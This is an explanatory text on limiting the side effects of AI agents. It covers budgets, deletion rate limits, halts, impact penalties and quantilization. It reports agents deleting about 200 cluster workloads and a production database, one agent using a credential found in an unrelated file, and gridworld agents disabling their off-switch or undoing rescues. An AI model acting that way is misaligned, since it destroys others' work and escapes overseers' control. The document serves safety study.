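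The agent cannot lose more than it has left, so the full loss from a bad outcome matters less to it as its balance falls. With a balance of b, it treats a loss of L as the smaller of L and b, and someone else bears any loss beyond b.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so on average it pays nothing. An agent with $1 and one round left should pick gold, because it would end with $2 from silver but with either $11 or nothing from gold, an average of $5.50. With three rounds left, starting with gold is still slightly better, averaging $6.88 against $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds left, the agent should start with silver, because always picking silver guarantees $11, while starting with gold carries a 50% chance of losing both its dollar and the chance to play the remaining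 rounds.

In this model, an agent with a large balance picks the action with the best average result. An agent with a low balance is cautious if many rounds remain and reckless if few do. The person who deployed it may want it to choose differently, because they pay the other $9 when the gold coin loses.

A larger penalty for bad outcomes doesn't solve this. If the gold coin cost $1,000 when it lost, an agent with $1 would still lose only $1. The designer has to make a safe action more rewarding instead, which works only if some action cannot lead to the bad outcome.

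Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models the coin problem. The three reasoning models, OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold with three rounds left and silver with ten. The other two, which lacked extended reasoning, chose silver both times. The reasoning models also chose silver in the short game when told to think as little as possible. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result.

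The test is weak evidence about how agents behave on real tasks. The models were instructed to maximise their expected winnings and told that the game would end when the money ran out, so the reasoning models were solving a stated problem. Unlike the money in the game, a token budget only shrinks, even when the agent succeeds. The mathematical model assumes a single resource, known odds and a perfectly rational agent, and none of these assumptions fits a typical language-model agent well.

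A similar incentive could still arise if an agent's success depends only on finishing. An agent with 2,000 tokens left might skip the tests and install its program at once, because running out before finishing would count as a failure anyway. If the program then breaks something, someone else has to repair it because the agent's session is over. It is not yet known whether real agents do this as their tokens run low, but developers could test it by running the same task with different amounts of budget remaining.

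Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that an agent nearing its limit should simplify its approach, accept lower quality or ask for a larger budget. This would avoid an abrupt stop like the one in Avilla's tutorial. But an agent can adapt only if it knows its remaining budget, and that knowledge would also give it a reason to gamble.

### Small costs with large consequences

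The main weakness of a resource budget is that an agent's consumption is a poor measure of the harm it does. A command to delete a customer database can be as short as a command to list its contents, so both use about the same number of tokens. The Blue Whale Unit had a similar flaw. It counted whales by the oil they yielded, so the total did not show how much harm the catch did to each species.

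A token count also leaves out services the agent buys. Suppose an agent rents 50 servers at $2 an hour each and never shuts them down. The request uses very few tokens, but after ten hours the servers have cost $1,000. If the agent runs out of tokens in the meantime, the software stops the agent, but the servers keep running. A spending limit would help only if it included the servers and someone checked their cost before the bill arrived.

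Foster points out that stopping an agent after it exceeds a limit may be too late, because it may already have taken irreversible actions. He recommends predicting what an agent will use and intervening earlier. This would help with runaway bills, although the BAGEN results suggest that the agent itself should not make the prediction. It would do little to prevent harmful actions that use few resources.

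Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If it runs out of tokens while moving records from one database to another, it may leave half of them in each. The reserve-and-settle system doesn't solve this either. Zhang notes that an accounting failure after an action cannot undo it, and that restoring an agent to an earlier saved state doesn't reverse its effects on outside systems. In Agent libOS, an agent therefore needs both enough budget and a separate right to carry out each operation.

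## Limits on what agents change: a mass deletion and the rate limits that followed

A right to carry out an operation, like those in Agent libOS, controls what kind of action an agent may take but not how often. An agent with the right to delete one program can usually delete hundreds. Malhotra describes how this happened at Anthropic and how engineers there have since limited what agents can change.

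### About 200 workloads in 90 seconds

Malhotra's team runs the systems that automatically test and merge the company's code. He had an agent clean up a computing cluster by listing the workloads (programs running on the cluster) that no longer seemed useful and deleting them. One step in building the list returned nothing, which removed the filter, so the selection matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 of them in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training runs that may not have saved their progress, so nobody knows how much work was permanently lost.

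The agent used Malhotra's own access token, a digital key that let it do anything he could do, so it didn't break any access rule. Taking away its permission to delete would have prevented the accident, but a cleanup agent has to delete things, so a person would then have to approve each deletion.

### A cap that refills

After the incident, a neighbouring team capped hourly deletions for each kind of resource and namespace. The cluster checks every deletion request before acting on it.

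Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the loop after a few tens of workloads. Suppose the cap is 20 deletions and the allowance refills steadily at 20 an hour. In any period of t hours, the agent can then make at most

20 + 20t deletions

At the pace of the incident, an agent under this rate limit would use up its first 20 deletions in nine seconds. It would reach 200 after nine hours instead of 90 seconds, so people would have most of a working day to notice. But a rate limit doesn't cap the total. Over a 60-hour weekend, the same agent could delete 1,220 workloads, so a long task also needs a cap on total deletions.

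A limit of 20 deletions an hour still allows 40 within two minutes if the full allowance resets at the start of each hour, because an agent can make 20 at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00.

Separate caps for each namespace can add up to a large allowance. If the 200 workloads had been spread evenly over 20 namespaces, a cap of 20 deletions per namespace would not have blocked any of the deletions, because each namespace would have lost only ten workloads. Adding a cap on each agent's total deletions across the cluster would prevent this.

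People sometimes need to delete far more than the cap allows, so the team included a bypass. The bypass doesn't work inside an agent's session, so an agent that needs it has to ask a person to run the command.

The evidence for these measures comes from one engineer's talk about his own company's systems. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of similar agents with and without the cap, and Malhotra's "few tens" is an estimate of what would have happened. The cap almost certainly limits deletions, since the cluster can't carry out more than the check allows. It is much less clear how much harm the cap prevents, or how often it blocks useful work.

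### Why a halt comes too late

Another approach is to watch the agent and stop it when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The cleanup agent deleted 200 workloads in 90 seconds, or about 2.2 a second. At that rate, it would have deleted about 78 more in 35 seconds, even if someone had ordered the halt as soon as the first one disappeared.

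Other agents have reportedly worked faster. The coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds (TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, said an agent had deleted the company's main database in nine seconds (Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*).

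| Case | What the agent deleted | Time taken | Further losses during a 35-second halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cluster | about 200 workloads | 90 seconds | about 78 workloads |
| Developer's files | 48,000 files | 103 seconds | about 16,300 files |
| PocketOS | database and backups | 9 seconds | none, because everything had gone |

These figures assume a steady pace and leave out the time someone needs to notice the problem. According to TechSpot, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if staff can't rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. All the deletions in the table would have finished long before that.

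Even an instant halt may not stop a deletion that has already begun. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that the system blocks a job the next time it requests output from the model. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. Even without that delay, if an agent has already issued a single command to delete everything on a list, the command can finish without further model output. A limit on deletions therefore has to work between the agent and the cluster, before each deletion.

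OpenAI's system is better suited to misbehaviour that continues for minutes or hours. If the control system fails or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests until it is working again. A deletion cap needs the same feature, because otherwise deletions would go through unchecked if the cap's check failed.

### When one deletion is enough

Even a cap of one deletion an hour wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because an AI agent deleted its production database with a single request. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that the agent was working on a test version of the software when its credentials failed. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway. This removed the database and its backups. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered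 AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* puts the disruption at more than 30 hours, although PocketOS eventually got the data back.

A cap has a milder form of the same weakness whenever some items matter much more than others. Suppose five of the 200 workloads are irreplaceable and the agent deletes 20 at random before the cap stops it. The cap reduces the expected number of irreplaceable workloads lost from five to 0.5, but the chance of losing at least one is still 41%.

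Malhotra deals with this by asking, for each kind of action, whether the agent could restore the previous state by itself and how bad a mistake would be. If it could and the possible damage is acceptable, the system records the action and lets it proceed. Otherwise a second person has to approve it, and the record must include the reason. He calls this the undo test. Deleting a colleague's running job fails the test because nobody can bring a running program back.

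The test can divide a single task, such as releasing a new software feature. An agent may switch the feature on for test systems and the company's own staff, watch for bug reports, and switch it off again. But it can only propose releasing the feature to customers, because that step needs a key the agent doesn't have.

A planned way to undo an agent's actions may fail. PocketOS had backups, but the request that deleted its database deleted them too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with production server access that wiped a finished season and months of work. An organisation that relies on backups should keep them where the agent can't delete them and check that it can restore the data.

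Providers can sometimes make deletions reversible. After the PocketOS incident, Railway restored the data and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before deleting anything permanently, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. A 48-hour wait gives people far more time to step in than any halt could. It works for stored data, but not for running programs or emails already sent.

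Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for securing AI agents, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. A list of failures also can't show how common they are, because it leaves out runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Errors that stay hidden

Being able to undo an action helps little if nobody notices the mistake, so Malhotra also distinguishes actions whose errors show immediately from those whose errors stay hidden.

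His example is an automated test that engineers have switched off because it was unreliable. If an agent switches the test back on too early, the checks on new code fail, and an engineer can easily switch it off again. If an agent wrongly switches off a good test, all the checks still pass and a bug may reach users. The agent may therefore switch tests on by itself, but only the engineer on call can switch them off. A cap on the number of changes to tests would treat both actions the same.

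Some problems are visible only in the total number of actions an agent takes. Another of the team's agents investigates failed jobs, and the team tracks how many investigations it opens each hour. One morning the number rose far above normal and set off an alarm. Each investigation looked reasonable on its own, but dozens of jobs had failed because of the same infrastructure fault. The team added a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to look for a shared cause first.

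Malhotra says a sentence like this works about 80% of the time. If each occasion is independent, the agent has only about a one in three chance of following it five times in a row. That reliability is enough to reduce duplicate investigations but not to prevent mass deletions. Ramp Labs added a live count of remaining tokens to a coding agent's prompt and found no reference to the budget in more than 14,000 messages and no meaningful change in spending.

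An alarm on the total would have come too late to stop the 90-second deletion. It would be more useful against an agent that stays just under its hourly cap for a whole weekend, if the alarm reaches someone who can respond.

### Why an agent must not choose its own name

A per-agent cap works only if the system knows which agent is making each request. If the agent fills in its own name, it can use up the allowance for "Sachin" and continue as "Sachin two". It might do this without intending to cheat, for example by trying a different name after a refusal.

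In Malhotra's setup, every outgoing request passes through a proxy, a separate program that holds the real credentials and adds the agent's identity. The cluster attaches this identity to each job the agent starts, and any further jobs inherit it. The agent therefore can't get a new allowance by starting more jobs, just as a sub-agent in Agent libOS is still bound by its parent's token budget.

The PocketOS agent got around its limits by finding another credential. A proxy can't prevent this if files contain working credentials and the agent can contact the outside service directly. The organisation has to remove those credentials or block every route except the proxy.

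### Singapore's guidance

In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for organisations that deploy agents, according to its digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

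The June version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) supports most of the measures Malhotra describes. It warns that agents can act too fast for oversight to catch harmful actions in time. It recommends limits built into the software over instructions in a prompt, suggests rate limits on tool use, and advises human approval for irreversible actions such as permanent deletion.

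Under the framework's rule of thumb, people shouldn't give an agent more rights than they have themselves. The cleanup agent met this standard, since it had exactly Malhotra's rights. Under a stricter principle in the framework, an agent gets only the access its task requires. A cleanup agent would still need permission to delete workloads, so neither rule replaces a limit on the number of deletions.

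People who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without looking. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they answer. Very few rejections or very fast answers may mean that they have stopped checking. A refilling cap reduces the number of requests by letting routine deletions through, so people review only the unusually large ones.

The framework describes Dayos, a company that uses an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

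| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with regular audits |
| 30% | Faulty connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to customers | Nothing |

Dayos treats the first group as fully reversible, but access requests may not belong there under Malhotra's rule about hidden errors. If the agent gives an employee too much access, the employee has little reason to complain. An audit may find the mistake later. Dayos can then withdraw the access, but it can't take back any data the employee has already copied.

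Another company in the framework, Terminal 3, limits its payroll agent by value. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Unlike workloads, payments share a common unit, so one mistaken payment of $50,000 uses up as much of the cap as fifty payments of $1,000.

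## Limiting side effects that cannot be listed in advance

Most of the harm an agent might do can't be measured in a common unit, as payments can, and often nobody has thought of it beforehand. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents take extra actions that nobody authorised, such as writing to the wrong record or contacting an unintended recipient. Eleven language models worked on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. They took an unauthorised action in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Checking only whether the goal was achieved would have missed the unauthorised actions in those successful runs. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others.

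The test designers could list what counted as unauthorised in each task. Two research programmes try to limit harms that nobody has listed. One penalises the agent for how much it changes the world, and the other keeps the agent's behaviour close to behaviour that people already trust.

### Charging for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the general form of an impact penalty. At each step the agent receives

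task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The baseline is the state of the world the designer compares against, the deviation measures how far the actual state is from it, and β (beta) sets the size of the penalty for a given deviation. Under a penalty, a robot breaks eggs to make an omelette if the omelette earns enough reward, but it walks around a vase if breaking the vase would save only a few steps. A flat ban on irreversible changes would be simpler, but it would also stop the robot from making the omelette.

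### Three baselines

If side effects are measured against the obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, the agent can be penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room. Once the customer has eaten, the room can never return to its starting state, so an agent penalized for this difference takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it.

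Another choice is the inaction baseline, or how the world would look if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns a reward for removing it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the vase counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. So the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

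*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Under this stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized once for lifting the vase. At the next step the vase is safe whether or not the agent acts, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

The stepwise comparison can miss slow effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and when it does fall, it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing at that step. To catch this, the designer simulates two futures, one after the action and one after inaction, with the agent idle from then on in both. This requires a model that can predict what happens next.

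### Measuring the change

A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. This measure gives any irreversible change the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts the situations that an action puts out of reach:

deviation = average over all states of max(reachability after doing nothing − reachability after acting, 0)

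In the simplest version, reachability is 1 if the agent can reach a state and 0 if it can't. Suppose a box puzzle has 100 possible states, and the agent could reach 90 of them after doing nothing. If it pushes the box sideways, it can still reach 70 of those 90, and the deviation is 0.2. If it pushes the box into a corner, it can reach only 10 of them, and the deviation is 0.8. The simpler measure gives both moves the maximum penalty if the agent cannot return to the exact starting position after either.

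Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced, looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of other goals, which may be random and need have nothing to do with the task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(action) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Then

impact = sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / sum of Qᵢ(nothing)

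and the agent maximises its task reward minus λ × impact, where λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. The reasoning is that many goals depend on the same things. Breaking an expensive machine in a factory sets back every goal that needs the machine, probably including whatever the designer wanted but forgot to specify.

The formula penalizes gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that people have shut down can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch improves its prospects for almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that improvement.

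### A price is different from a budget

Suppose the agent has three other goals and two ways to do its task.

| Choice | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Impact | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Detour | 10 | 7.5 | 6 | 0.021 | 0.9 |

If the agent does nothing, the three goals are worth 24 in total. The shortcut changes that by 6, so its impact is 6/24, or 0.25. The detour changes it by 0.5, so its impact is about 0.021. With the penalty, the shortcut scores 1.0 − 0.25λ and the detour scores 0.9 − 0.021λ. The agent therefore takes the detour only if λ exceeds 0.1/0.229, or about 0.44.

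A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty set by λ. If the shortcut's reward rises to 2.0, the agent takes it unless λ exceeds 4.8. The penalty also doesn't limit total impact. With λ at 0.5, each detour earns the agent 0.89 after the penalty, so it repeats the detour as long as there is work to do. After 1,000 detours the total impact is about 20.8, as much as 83 shortcuts.

A budget of 0.1 on total impact rules out the shortcut, however large its reward. It also allows only four detours, because a fifth would bring the total to 0.104. The agent must then stop or ask for a larger budget, even if the fifth detour would be harmless and valuable. Adding up impact over time is also not quite exact, because the formula divides each loss by what the agent could achieve by doing nothing. If that amount has fallen to 12, the same loss of 0.5 counts twice as much.

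The experiments with impact penalties described below all use a price.

### Tests on small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure on small grids, with 20 runs each, scoring desired behaviour as 1 and bad behaviour as 0. A badly designed penalty could be worse than none. In the sushi test, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, but agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. In the vase test, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, but several penalties with the inaction baseline led to scores of 0. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well on all three main tests.

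These results show the penalties at their best. For each penalty and board, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour. They could do this because they had already defined good behaviour on each board, which a designer worried about unforeseen harm cannot do.

Turner and colleagues tested the agent on five boards, each with a different side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt, and blocking a pallet that was on its way to someone. The agent passed if it avoided the side effect and completed its task. It did not have to complete the task on the off-switch board, where the best outcome was to accept shutdown.

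| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
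| Attainable utility, no simulated future | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The table is stronger evidence for the stepwise baseline and for counting gains than for attainable utility itself, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same design choices. They normally used 30 random goals as the other goals but found, more surprisingly, that five were enough to produce careful behaviour on the crate board.

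The full version also had a perfect model of its board, so it could predict that disabling the switch would prevent a shutdown two steps later. The version that learned by trial and error compared outcomes only one step ahead, and it disabled the switch.

### SafeLife

Amodei and colleagues had suggested starting with toy environments and then moving to realistic ones. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) took a step toward realism with a test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes to life when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies when it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbours. One misplaced cell can therefore set off changes that spread far across the board.

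The agent walks around a board of 26 by 26 squares, adding and removing cells. It earns one point for each unwanted red cell it removes and three for each living cell it creates on a blue target. Among the targets are fragile green patterns that do not affect the agent's reward. Wainwright and Eckersley measured the damage to these patterns by comparing the board with and without the agent. For each version, they averaged the positions of the green cells over 1,000 successive states, then calculated how far the cells would have to move to turn one average into the other.

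The benchmark has 100 fixed levels of each type, and the agent must complete at least half its task before it can leave a level. Agents trained with a standard method earned high rewards but tended to cause large side effects. A very simple impact penalty made them safe only in limited situations.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used a single randomly generated goal, and the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. This was an advance on the small grids, although SafeLife is still a simulation with a few fixed rules.

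### Where impact penalties fail

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reviewed the remaining problems. One is that doing nothing can be dangerous, as it is for the robot holding a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues point out that using inaction as the baseline can also leave side effects unpenalized. When an agent drives a car on a winding road, doing nothing would lead to a crash at any moment, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but then someone has to define a safe default for every task.

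Offsetting is also sometimes right. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and keeps the penalty even if the agent then closes the door. The inaction baseline rewards closing the door, but it also rewards putting the rescued vase back on the belt. A good baseline would have to distinguish changes the agent makes along the way, such as opening a door, from the results the task was meant to achieve.

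A different problem arises in chaotic environments, where small actions have large, unpredictable effects and everything the agent does leaves the world far from the baseline. Suppose this noise adds 1.0 to the impact of both the shortcut and the detour in the earlier example. The agent still prefers the detour to the shortcut only if λ exceeds 0.44, but it now does nothing if λ exceeds 0.88, compared with about 43 without the noise. If the noise adds 3.0, no value of λ makes the agent take the detour. It takes the shortcut when λ is below about 0.31 and does nothing when λ is higher.

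This also makes the weight hard to set safely. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. If the useful range is narrow, one step can turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm. Lindner and colleagues add that better prediction makes the problem worse, since an agent that foresees more of its effects is penalized for more of them. They suggest comparing the probabilities of different outcomes instead of two particular futures. SafeLife's averages are similar, but in levels with random cells, two runs without an agent still differ by roughly 10% of the number of those cells.

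Finally, the size of a change doesn't determine how much harm it does. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. The designer could add goals that toxic waste would make harder to achieve, but that means listing what matters, which the method was supposed to avoid.

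### Impact penalties for language-model agents

Nobody can calculate the value of every goal for an agent that has email and a web browser. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces the goals with scores from other models, called overseers. Each overseer scores a safe default and every action the agent is considering. For each action, the system adds up the differences between its scores and the default's, multiplies the sum by λ and subtracts the result from the action's usefulness.

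Instead of choosing λ in advance, they let it change after each action:

new λ = λ + step size × (harm observed − target rate)

With a step size of 0.1 and a target violation rate of 10%, each violation raises the weight λ by 0.09 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one action in ten is a violation.

Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games whose makers labelled 13 kinds of ethical violation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each action's usefulness, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table gives averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps.

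| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent earned about as much as it did without a penalty and committed about 40% fewer violations. Much of the harm in this game had therefore brought it no benefit. In a second test, a coding agent received some instructions to hide security flaws in its work. The rate of flawed work again stayed close to the target, but the agent solved fewer problems.

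The mathematical guarantee covers the average over a long run. If a λ of 1 is enough to make the agent always choose the default, the violation rate with these settings can exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points over 100 steps and 1.1 points over 1,000. Like an hourly cap on deletions, a target rate doesn't limit the total, so a 5% target allows about 500 violations in 10,000 actions. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because λ rises only after something has gone wrong. The method also needs a safe default, which in the games was whichever action involved the fewest violations.

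The method also adjusts only to detected harm. In the games, the detector was a language model that looked for violations in the benchmark's own categories. An unforeseen kind of harm might worry the overseers and so increase the penalty for that action, but if the detector missed it, λ would fall as if no harm had occurred.

Developers can also apply a penalty during training. *RLVP* (2026) penalises violations that a program can check as the agent works, and rewards the agent for completing its task. When the researchers removed the reward and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run, because the agent could avoid violations by doing nothing. The full method also gave credit for required steps and used demonstrations of good behaviour. It consistently achieved high success with almost no violations, but this result covers only violations that someone had defined.

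Judging the tool instead of its effects takes less work. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The standard lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive. These labels are only advisory. They are also coarse, since a deletion tool has the same label whether the agent uses it on a draft or on a customer database.

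### Choosing among trusted behaviours

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, needs no measure of impact. It starts from a trusted distribution, which is a set of behaviours and how often each occurs, such as the actions a skilled person takes in the same job. The agent ranks these by how well they would achieve its task, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to how often it occurs in that distribution. When q is 1, the agent imitates the person. As q approaches zero, the agent gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action.

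MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system asked to cure cancer. The system might find that it could reduce cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common. An ordinary maximiser would choose that plan if it scored highest, but a quantilizer rarely would, because people almost never do such a thing.

The guarantee follows from a short proof. Let p(a) be the chance that the trusted person takes action a, and c(a) the harm that action does. Nobody needs to know c, but it must never be negative. The actions the quantilizer keeps originally had a combined chance of q, so to make their chances add up to 1 it divides each by q. Every action above the cutoff now has a chance of p(a)/q. An action that straddles the cutoff has a smaller chance than that, and those below have none. No action's chance therefore exceeds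 p(a)/q, and

expected harm ≤ sum of c(a) × p(a)/q = (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted behaviour

Suppose one in 10,000 of a skilled operator's actions causes $100,000 of damage, an average of $10 per action. A quantilizer with q set to 0.1 would cause at most $100 of damage per action on average, and setting q to 0.01 would raise that limit to $1,000. A maximiser could cause $100,000 of damage every time, if the damaging action scores best. If the owner will accept average damage of up to $50 per action, q must be at least 10/50, or 0.2.

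*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other rule offers a better guarantee under these assumptions. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted person does, all the harm might lie in that action. The best rule therefore gives the top-scoring actions exactly the largest chance allowed, as a quantilizer does. Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* points out that blending the task score with a bonus for resembling people works less well, because an agent that maximises the blend tends to settle on a single action, which might contain any amount of hidden harm.

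### How the bound weakens over many choices

Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated choices. Suppose a company keeps three backups of its data, and a trusted operator clearing up storage has an independent 10% chance of deleting each one. The chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 then makes the same three choices, and its score rises with the space it frees. At each step, the best tenth of the trusted behaviour consists entirely of deletions, so the quantilizer deletes all three backups every time, making their total loss 1,000 times as likely.

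The limit on each choice still holds, since no single deletion became more than ten times as likely. But each choice can multiply the chance of a particular sequence by up to 1/q, so the bound over n choices is (1/q)ⁿ. Even a mild q of 0.9 allows a factor of about 194 after 50 choices. Keeping the factor to 10 over 50 choices would require a q of about 0.955, so the agent could discard only the worst 4.5% of options at each choice.

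If the harms add up, the total bound stays at 1/q. For example, if each lost backup costs $100 and losing all three costs nothing extra, the operator causes $30 of harm on average and the agent $300, ten times as much. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to tasks with many steps by assuming that the unknown harm adds up in this way, and gives an efficient way to compute the best policy. The extension doesn't cover cases where the harm comes from losing all three backups together.

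The agent can avoid the problem by choosing among whole plans. In the backup example, it would rank every combination of deletions and pick from the best tenth. The operator would delete all three backups one time in a thousand, so the agent would do so one time in a hundred, only ten times as often. However, it is hard to find enough complete plans to choose from. For a task that takes several hours, someone would have to record or simulate many trusted attempts from beginning to end.

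### When the guarantee doesn't apply

The proof assumes that hidden effects are always harmful. Suppose half of a trader's ordinary trades each do $1 million of unnoticed harm to other people, and the other half each do them $1 million of unnoticed good. On average the trader does no net harm. But if the harmful trades also score best, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 makes only those, and causes $1 million of harm each time. In its announcement, MIRI warned that this weakness arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

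Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a known ceiling but hidden gains do not, either imitation or maximisation has a better guarantee than quantilization.

Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, giving the agent a misleading score in each. A car was supposed to drive to a finish line but earned points for moving right, and a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned points for leaning. In a pinball game, the agent could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The trusted behaviour came from recordings of people playing: 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

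In all three tasks, the maximisers earned high scores but performed badly, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 did much better than plain imitation in the robot task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. Even there, the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and Carey's were neural networks that had learned to approximate one from a limited number of recordings.

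Best-of-N sampling is an easy way to do something similar with language models. A model writes N answers, and a separate scoring model picks the one it rates highest. An answer can win only if it is among the N, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance in a single attempt. The expected harm is therefore at most N times that of one ordinary answer, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q at 1/N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that the scoring model may be accurate only on typical answers, so picking the highest score can still favour an unusual answer that it overrates. The paper proposes lowering the scores of answers about which the scoring model is uncertain.

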